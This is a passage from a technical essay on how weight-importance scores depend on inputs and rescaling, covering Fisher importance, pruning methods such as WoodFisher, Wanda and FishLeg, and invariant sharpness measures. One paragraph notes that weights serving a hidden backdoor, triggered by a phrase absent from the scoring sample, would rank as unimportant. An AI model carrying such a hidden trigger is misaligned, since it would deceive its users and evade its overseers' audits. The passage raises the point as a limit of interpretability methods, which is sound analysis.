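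These importances can be combined across inputs without choosing proportions. If one set of pieces is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should be enough for both, because each input tolerates the pieces it does not need. Each input must tolerate every combination of those unneeded pieces. Otherwise, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, one could invent a separate piece for each training example that reproduces its output, which would amount to a lookup table. In practice the tolerance is limited. A 20-step search for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces produced a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search produced 40.2.

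The input distribution still influences what the pieces are. The training penalties are averages over batches of text, and one of them depends on how often each piece is important. A mechanism that rarely occurs in the text therefore has little effect on the decomposition. The count of pieces in use also leaves out any piece whose average importance is below one millionth.

The KL divergence and the values of g do not depend on the scale of the weights, but the training loss does contain a plain Euclidean distance. For each matrix W, the leftover Δ is W minus the sum of the pieces, and the loss includes

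(1/N) × the sum over all entries of Δ_ij²

where N is the number of weights in all the matrices. Multiplying W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10 leaves attention unchanged. For the same decomposition, however, it makes the penalty on the leftover of W_Q 100 times larger and that on W_K 100 times smaller. Training on the rescaled model would therefore favour accuracy in one matrix over the other. The effect may be small, because the method treats the leftover as an unimportant piece, so the penalties on the outputs already require the model to work without it. The distance is there because those penalties work imperfectly. Apart from this term, the approach suits attention better than single-weight scores do, since a change of basis turns each piece into another piece of the same simple form.

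Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, drop the Euclidean distance between weights. They argue that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone do not determine which one reflects what the model does. Their main loss compares the matrix's real output with the combined output of the active pieces, on activations from real text. If every piece is active and E is the error in the weights, this is

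average of |Ea|² = trace(E A Eᵀ)

where a is the input to the matrix and A is the average of aaᵀ. This is K-FAC's squared length without the gradient part. It does not depend on the scale of the matrix's inputs, but it still measures Euclidean distance between its outputs. They divide by the variance of the outputs, which cancels a factor common to all of them but not a different factor for each.

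They tested both methods on one matrix in each of three models. A language model had to pick the odd one out among five text excerpts, four of which activated the same piece. On Qwen-3-8B, it succeeded 57% of the time with the new method and 22% with the older one, compared with 20% for guessing. This does not isolate the effect of the Euclidean term, because the new method differs in several other ways, and tests of that term within the older method gave mixed results. The term was also the only part of the older loss that did not depend on the inputs, so without it, nothing in the loss requires the pieces to account for weights that the sample never uses.

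### Defect or part of the meaning

In practice, it is fair to call the dependence on inputs a defect. Two teams can rank the same network's weights differently because they used different samples, and anyone who wants a particular weight to rank higher can look for a sample that favours it. A reported Fisher ranking is therefore incomplete without its q. The complaint is strongest when nobody knows which inputs matter. For example, if a model has a hidden backdoor activated by a phrase that appears in no sample, the weights that serve only the backdoor will rank near the bottom.

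But changing the inputs can change the effect of deleting a weight, which rescaling never does. In the example with five choices, deleting a weight of unit 1 causes an average KL divergence of 1.8 on the training data and 10.8 on the inputs that users supply, so a single score would be wrong for at least one of them. Importance in this sense is relative to a set of inputs.

This is a good defence of what Fisher importance measures, but the inputs are still missing. A publisher that wants to know which weights reproduce its articles can average over those articles. The person looking for the backdoor has no such set, and separate scores for prose, code and mathematics will not help if none of those samples contains the trigger phrase.

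## Which scores predict the damage from removing weights

A score can be exactly invariant and averaged over the right inputs, yet still poorly predict the effect of removing weights. Testing it requires removing weights and comparing the result with the prediction. In the four-weight network, this takes a few lines of algebra. For real networks, the evidence comes from pruning experiments, most of which change several things at once.

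### Removing several weights at once

Fisher importance exactly predicts the damage from deleting any single weight of the four-weight network. But pruning deletes many weights together. One can predict the combined damage by adding up the single-weight estimates, or by computing ½ dᵀFd with the whole Fisher matrix, including the off-diagonal entries that link pairs of weights. The table compares both predictions with the true average KL divergence when x1 and x2 are 1 on every input.

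| Weights deleted | True damage | Full formula ½ dᵀFd | Sum of single estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| u1 and v1 | 18 | 72 | 36 |
| u1 and u2 | 50 | 50 | 26 |
| u1 and u2, if v2 were −1 | 2 | 2 | 26 |

Deleting either u1 or v1 removes unit 1's contribution and lowers the output by 6. Deleting the other as well changes nothing further. The sum of the single-weight estimates therefore counts the loss twice. The full formula overestimates the loss by a factor of four, because it treats the output as linear in both weights. It predicts a fall of 6 for each weight, or 12 in total, and then squares that total.

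The weights u1 and u2 are in the same layer, and the output is linear in them until they reach zero, so the full formula is exact. Adding the separate estimates for the two weights ignores whether the two units change the output in the same direction or cancel each other. The full matrix therefore improves the estimate for weights in the same layer but can worsen it for weights in successive layers.

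### Weights that feed a normalization layer

The Fisher matrix can also miss the damage entirely. Suppose a unit receives two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1, through weights of 3 and 4. A normalization step divides the unit's signal by its current standard deviation, which is 5, so the output is 0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2. As before, the output has Gaussian noise of variance 1.

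Multiplying both weights by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged, so the Fisher length of the whole weight vector is zero. The formula therefore predicts that deleting both weights does no damage, but deleting them removes the unit's signal and makes the output constant, with an average KL divergence of 0.5. Shrinking both weights by 99%, or by 99.99%, is harmless, and all the damage happens at the last step to zero. Every derivative along the way is zero, so adding more terms to the Taylor series would not help.

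The same problem distorts the scores of single weights. Let p be a weight's share of the squared norm, here 9/25 = 0.36 for the first weight and 0.64 for the second. Then

predicted damage from deleting the weight = ½ p(1 − p)

true damage = 1 − √(1 − p)

Fisher importance predicts damage of 0.115 from removing either weight, but the true damage is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Weight magnitude ranks the two correctly. In another case, a weight with 90% of the squared norm has the same Fisher importance as one with 10%, although deleting the larger weight does about 13 times as much damage.

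For small p, both formulas are close to p/2, so the error hardly matters in a unit with hundreds of weights of similar size. The error also disappears if the layer uses stored statistics, as batch normalization does after training, because the output is then linear in the weights.

In both examples the Fisher matrix is right about small changes, but deletion is not a small change.

### Curvature against magnitude

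Most modern pruning methods based on curvature descend from Optimal Brain Surgeon (1992), a successor to Optimal Brain Damage. It deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the predicted damage after the best adjustment is

w_k² / (2 [H⁻¹]_kk)

*WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) replaces H with the empirical Fisher matrix plus a small damping term, and inverts the result with little computation, using gradients from a few hundred examples.

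Rescaling symmetry can make this score predict zero damage when the true damage is not zero. Suppose we delete u1 in the four-weight network and raise v1 from 3 to 6 to compensate. This change is (−2, 3), which lies along the orbit and has zero Fisher length, so the predicted damage is zero. But with u1 = 0 the unit outputs zero whatever v1 is, and the true damage is 18 m1. The same argument works for every hidden ReLU unit, since subtracting all of its incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones is also a change along the orbit. With the exact, undamped Fisher matrix, every weight attached to a hidden unit would therefore score zero. Damping makes the scores positive, but they are still wrong. With m1 = 1 and a damping of 0.01, the predicted damage from deleting u1 is 0.065, while the true damage is 18.

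For large models, Singh and Alistarh save computation by keeping only small blocks along the diagonal of the matrix. If no block contains both the incoming and the outgoing weights of a unit, the false compensation cannot occur, so this cruder approximation can give a better score than the full matrix.

Their own check of the quadratic approximation is consistent with this. In a trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, they measured the training loss along directions that prune half the weights in one layer. The predicted loss was close to the actual loss in all three layers they tried. They also compared the empirical Fisher matrix with the matrix of second derivatives in small networks and found a similar structure but a different overall scale, even after one epoch of training. A common scale factor does not change how weights are ranked, so this weakens Kunstner and colleagues' objection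 to the empirical Fisher when it is used for pruning.

In one-step pruning without retraining, WoodFisher clearly beat ranking all weights by magnitude. With gradual pruning and retraining, it matched or beat the best methods of the time on ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet-50. But unlike magnitude pruning, WoodFisher uses data, is nearly invariant under rescaling, and adjusts the surviving weights, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences produced the gain.

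McGowan, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model Compression Techniques with FishLeg*, give a more recent comparison. They pruned a ResNet-18 until two of every four neighbouring weights were zero, a pattern that some graphics chips can exploit. Test accuracies were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 83.4% | 55.4% |
| Weight magnitude | 80.3% | 47.5% |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 81.5% | 52.0% |
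| FishLeg | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Optimal Brain Surgeon and FishLeg both score weights with an estimate of the inverse Fisher matrix, and both beat magnitude by 1.2 to 4.5 points. The gap between the two can be much larger. With 95% of the weights removed on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84% with FishLeg and only 60% with Optimal Brain Surgeon. McGowan and colleagues retrained for an epoch after each pruning step, using FishLeg's own optimizer for FishLeg and gradient descent with momentum for the other methods, so the figures compare whole procedures rather than scores alone. They show that a Fisher-based procedure can work very well, but that using the Fisher matrix is not enough to ensure a good result.

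Navarrete, Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues (2025) used a design that comes closer to isolating the score in *What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*. They pruned networks before training, using scores that cover all four combinations of being invariant or not and using data or not. Magnitude is not invariant and uses no data, SynFlow is invariant but uses no data, the diagonal Fisher entry alone uses data but is not invariant, and the squared weight times that entry is invariant and uses data. They also tried second derivatives estimated with random probes, with and without multiplying by the squared weight.

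The scores based on random probes matched or beat the established methods for pruning before training on several kinds of image classifier. At 90% sparsity and above, one of these scores even beat magnitude pruning of a fully trained network. However, the scores were applied to untrained networks, so the result concerns which connections make a network easy to train. Earlier work on SynFlow found that shuffling which connections were kept within each layer made almost no difference to how easily the network trained. The result is only weak evidence about the damage from removing weights from a trained network.

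### What Wanda's lead over magnitude consists of

For language models, retraining after pruning is expensive, so many methods skip it. One of them is Wanda, which *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced. For the weight from input j to output i, its score is

|W_ij| × ‖x_j‖

where ‖x_j‖ is the norm of input j's signals on the calibration set. For each output separately, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. It does not adjust the remaining ones. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes the compression of a Polish language model, summarizes the record: Wanda does much better than magnitude and about as well as SparseGPT, which also needs second derivatives.

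Wanda's score adds only the input norm to weight magnitude, and this makes its choice of weights invariant to rescaling a layer's inputs and outputs. Suppose we rescale the network so that output i of a layer grows by a factor r_i and input j by a factor c_j. The weight W_ij becomes r_i W_ij / c_j, and the norm of its input becomes c_j ‖x_j‖. The factor c_j cancels, so the score is multiplied by r_i. Wanda only compares weights leading to the same output, and r_i is the same for all of them, so their ranking doesn't change.

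This invariance covers all the rescalings in the first section: ReLU units, SwiGLU channels, weights before a normalization layer, and the query–key and value–output pairs in attention. It also covers a change in the units of the network's inputs, to which path magnitude is not invariant. If Wanda ranked all the weights in a layer together, the factors r_i would affect the ranking and the invariance would be lost. A rotation inside an attention head still changes the result, as it does for any score of single weights.

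Within one output, Wanda is also a simplified Fisher score. With δ_i as in K-FAC, the Fisher importance of W_ij is

W_ij² × the average of δ_i² x_j²

If the two factors in the average are unrelated, this becomes W_ij² times the average of δ_i² times the average of x_j². The average of δ_i² is the same for the whole row, so weights within a row rank in the same order as under Wanda's score. In the four-weight network, v1 and v2 lead to the same output. The mean square of unit 1's signal is 4 m1, so Wanda's squared score per example is 9 × 4 m1 = 36 m1 for v1. The same calculation gives 16 m2 for v2, and both values equal the weights' Fisher importances.

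It is hard to tell from the results whether Wanda beats magnitude because it is invariant or because it uses data, since the single factor ‖x_j‖ provides both the invariance and the data. *Wanda++* (2025) explains that magnitude pruning assumes inputs of similar size. This assumption fails badly in large language models, where a few signals are consistently much larger than the rest. Wanda corrects for this whether the difference comes from the model's choice of scale or from the text. For example, a signal may be 100 times larger than the others because the model multiplies it by a gain of 100 just before the layer and uses weights a hundredth of the size afterwards, which is only a choice of scale. Or it may be that large because of the text, with the gain and the weights at ordinary size.

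An experiment could test how much of Wanda's lead over magnitude pruning comes from fixing the scale of the weights and how much comes from the data. One would first multiply each gain into the weights that follow it, which needs no data, then prune by magnitude within each output and compare the result with Wanda. If magnitude pruning then matched Wanda, the lead would come from fixing the scale. Any remaining gap would come mostly from the data.

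According to *Wanda++*, adding the gradient of the loss to Wanda's score improves it further. A factor δ_i shared by all of an output's weights cannot change their ranking, so if weights are compared only within each output, the gain must come from differences that Wanda's factorization leaves out. For instance, some inputs are large mainly on the examples where the output matters.

### Holding the data fixed

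One recent experiment does vary the invariance of a score while keeping its data the same. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, scores whole hidden units. When Asiaee removes a unit, a constant takes the place of its signal, and one can fold the constant into the biases of the next layer. If the next layer produces the logits, the best constant under squared logit distance is the unit's average signal, and the damage is

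the variance of the unit's signal × the squared norm of its outgoing weights

Multiplying a unit's signal by c multiplies its variance by c², and dividing its outgoing weights by c divides their squared norm by c². These factors cancel in the score, so rescaling doesn't change it. Variance-based pruning, an existing method, uses only the variance, so its score depends on the scaling.

Replacing a unit with its average instead of zeroing its weight can reverse the ranking. In the earlier case, x2 is always 1, and x1 is 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Zeroing a weight gave importance 3.6 for unit 1 and 16 for unit 2. But unit 2's output is constant, so a constant of 4 replaces it perfectly and its score is 0, while unit 1's score is 36 × 0.09 = 3.24. Importance therefore depends on what replaces the removed part, as well as on the inputs.

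Asiaee tested the scores on the last hidden layer of two trained image classifiers, a small convolutional network with 256 units and a ResNet-56 with 64. Asiaee scaled each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. Each method kept half the units. In the small network, the invariant score selected the same units before and after the rescaling in every run. The units selected before and after had a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 for variance-based pruning and 0.36 for magnitude pruning, compared with about 0.33 for random choices.

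The difference also affected behaviour. Asiaee measured how well a reduced network imitates the original by making the same swap in both networks, replacing some internal signals with those from another input, and computing the KL divergence between their outputs. In the rescaled version of the small network, the divergence was 0.362 lower with the invariant score than with variance alone.

On the networks as training left them, the two scores were almost tied:

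| Network | Units kept | KL, invariant score | KL, variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 75% | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Small network | 50% | 0.431 | 0.447 |
| Small network | 25% | 1.034 | 1.077 |
| ResNet-56 | 75% | 0.697 | 0.714 |
| ResNet-56 | 50% | 1.842 | 1.880 |
| ResNet-56 | 25% | 3.232 | 3.224 |

With half the units kept in the small network, invariance lowered the divergence by 0.016, less than a twentieth of the reduction it gave after the rescaling. The ResNet-56's accuracy without retraining was also nearly the same with the invariant score as with variance alone. With half the units kept, it was 53.4% with the invariant score and 52.6% with variance alone. With a quarter kept, it was 28.4% and 28.6%.

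This agrees with Gonon and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment, in which path magnitude did no better than weight magnitude until they rescaled the network. One pair of scores uses data and the other does not, but in both cases making the score invariant helped little on networks straight from training and a great deal after artificial rescaling. The rescaling in Asiaee's test was also far larger than any Kim found in published models.

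Asiaee also pruned the last feed-forward layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and retrained it for ten epochs. Every method, including random selection, ended within 0.7 points of the original accuracy of 84.6%. The best single result, 85.3%, came from keeping a random quarter of the units. Even before retraining, accuracy was at least 83.2% with random selection, magnitude, variance and the invariant score. This layer has so much spare capacity that pruning it doesn't show which scores are better, and the same may be true of other benchmarks where the methods finish close together.

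A more refined score did worse. It weights each unit's error by the curvature of the loss and computes the best constant for each unit, but it left DeiT-Tiny with only 72% to 76% before retraining. Each constant is best if the other units stay unchanged, but removal changes many units together. In the small network, off-diagonal entries made up about 85% of the curvature within random groups of 32 units. (Singh and Alistarh justified their blocks by saying that the diagonal tends to dominate, but they were describing weights, not units.) With half the units kept, recomputing the scores as units were removed lowered the KL divergence from 0.710 to 0.597, still well above the simpler invariant score's 0.431.

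### Flatness as a second test

Research on flat minima has tested the value of invariance for longer. After Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp, several groups built sharpness measures that rescaling cannot change. If sensitivity to scale had been the main problem with earlier measures, the new ones should predict well how a network performs on new inputs.

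The most popular is adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. For small random changes with a relative size of ρ, the average rise is

½ ρ² × the sum over weights of w_i² H_ii

This is ρ² times the sum, over all the weights, of the same loss-sensitivity score that ranks weights for pruning. A worst-case version takes the most harmful change of a given relative size. A failure in this test would show how much one can expect from invariance alone, but it would not refute the pruning score, because predicting performance on new inputs is a different task from predicting the damage from deleting weights.

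*ASAM* (2021), which introduced adaptive sharpness, attributed the weak link between ordinary sharpness and generalization to sharpness's dependence on scale, and argued that removing this dependence strengthens the link. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on larger models. It used a rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

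Worst-case adaptive sharpness had a near-zero or negative correlation with test error across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Across 50 BERT language models that differed only in random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45% to 95%. In 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness tracked test error well among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but poorly when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared all of them. Average-case sharpness tracked test error no better. Sharpness mostly reflected the learning rate, which sometimes goes with better generalization and sometimes with worse.

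They explain part of the failure with a model close to the four-weight network, in which each input has a coefficient that is the product of two weights. In the four-weight network the coefficients are 6 and 4. Depending on how one scales the changes to the weights, and on whether one takes the average or the worst case, invariant sharpness can equal the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, the sum of their squares, or the largest of them. Compare the network with one whose coefficients are 8 and 1:

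| Invariant measure | Coefficients 6 and 4 | Coefficients 8 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 10 | 9 |
| Sum of squares | 52 | 65 |
| Largest | 6 | 8 |

The second network is flatter by the sum of absolute values and sharper by the other two measures. Which invariant measure predicts generalization depends on the data. A low sum of absolute values is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, because it favours solutions with few large coefficients, but a small maximum coefficient is a better sign when all inputs matter about equally.

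Measures that are invariant to more reparameterizations do not reliably predict better either. The Fisher–Rao norm is the same for any two networks that compute the same function, while Rényi sharpness, from Zhang and colleagues, is unchanged by rescaling only when all the weights in a layer are multiplied by the same factor. Yet on several small image classifiers, Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training loss. Zhang and colleagues chose its free parameter to give the highest correlation, so its advantage may be somewhat inflated.

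They also compared two training methods that seek flat minima. One limits the plain size of the weight changes, and the other uses adaptive sharpness. In six tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the adaptive method ranged from 0.16 points worse to 0.34 points better. It was 1.9 points better on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.6 points worse when they fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

One possible defence is that adaptive sharpness is not invariant enough for transformers, because it handles rescaling but not a general change of basis inside an attention head. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, built a measure that handles both. It uses a metric on pairs such as W_Q and W_K that gives matching lengths in every basis, and it changes the weights along the metric's shortest paths, which are curved, instead of along straight lines. They tried two such metrics and compared the results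 with the generalization gap:

| Models | τ, adaptive sharpness | τ, fully invariant sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 networks with products of two weights | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, a language task | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Removing the remaining symmetry made the correlation stronger in every case, which is the best evidence so far that invariance helps reveal a real relationship. But the sign of the correlation differs between tasks. In about 85% of pairs of vision transformers, the sharper model had the smaller gap, while among the BERT models the flatter one usually did.

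The sign is also inconsistent for ordinary sharpness. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness was an unreliable guide for GPT-2 models, and that with AdamW the sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. Da Silva and colleagues do not know why the direction changes in their own results, but they suspect that the data play a part. They write that the measure is of limited use for prediction until the change is explained.
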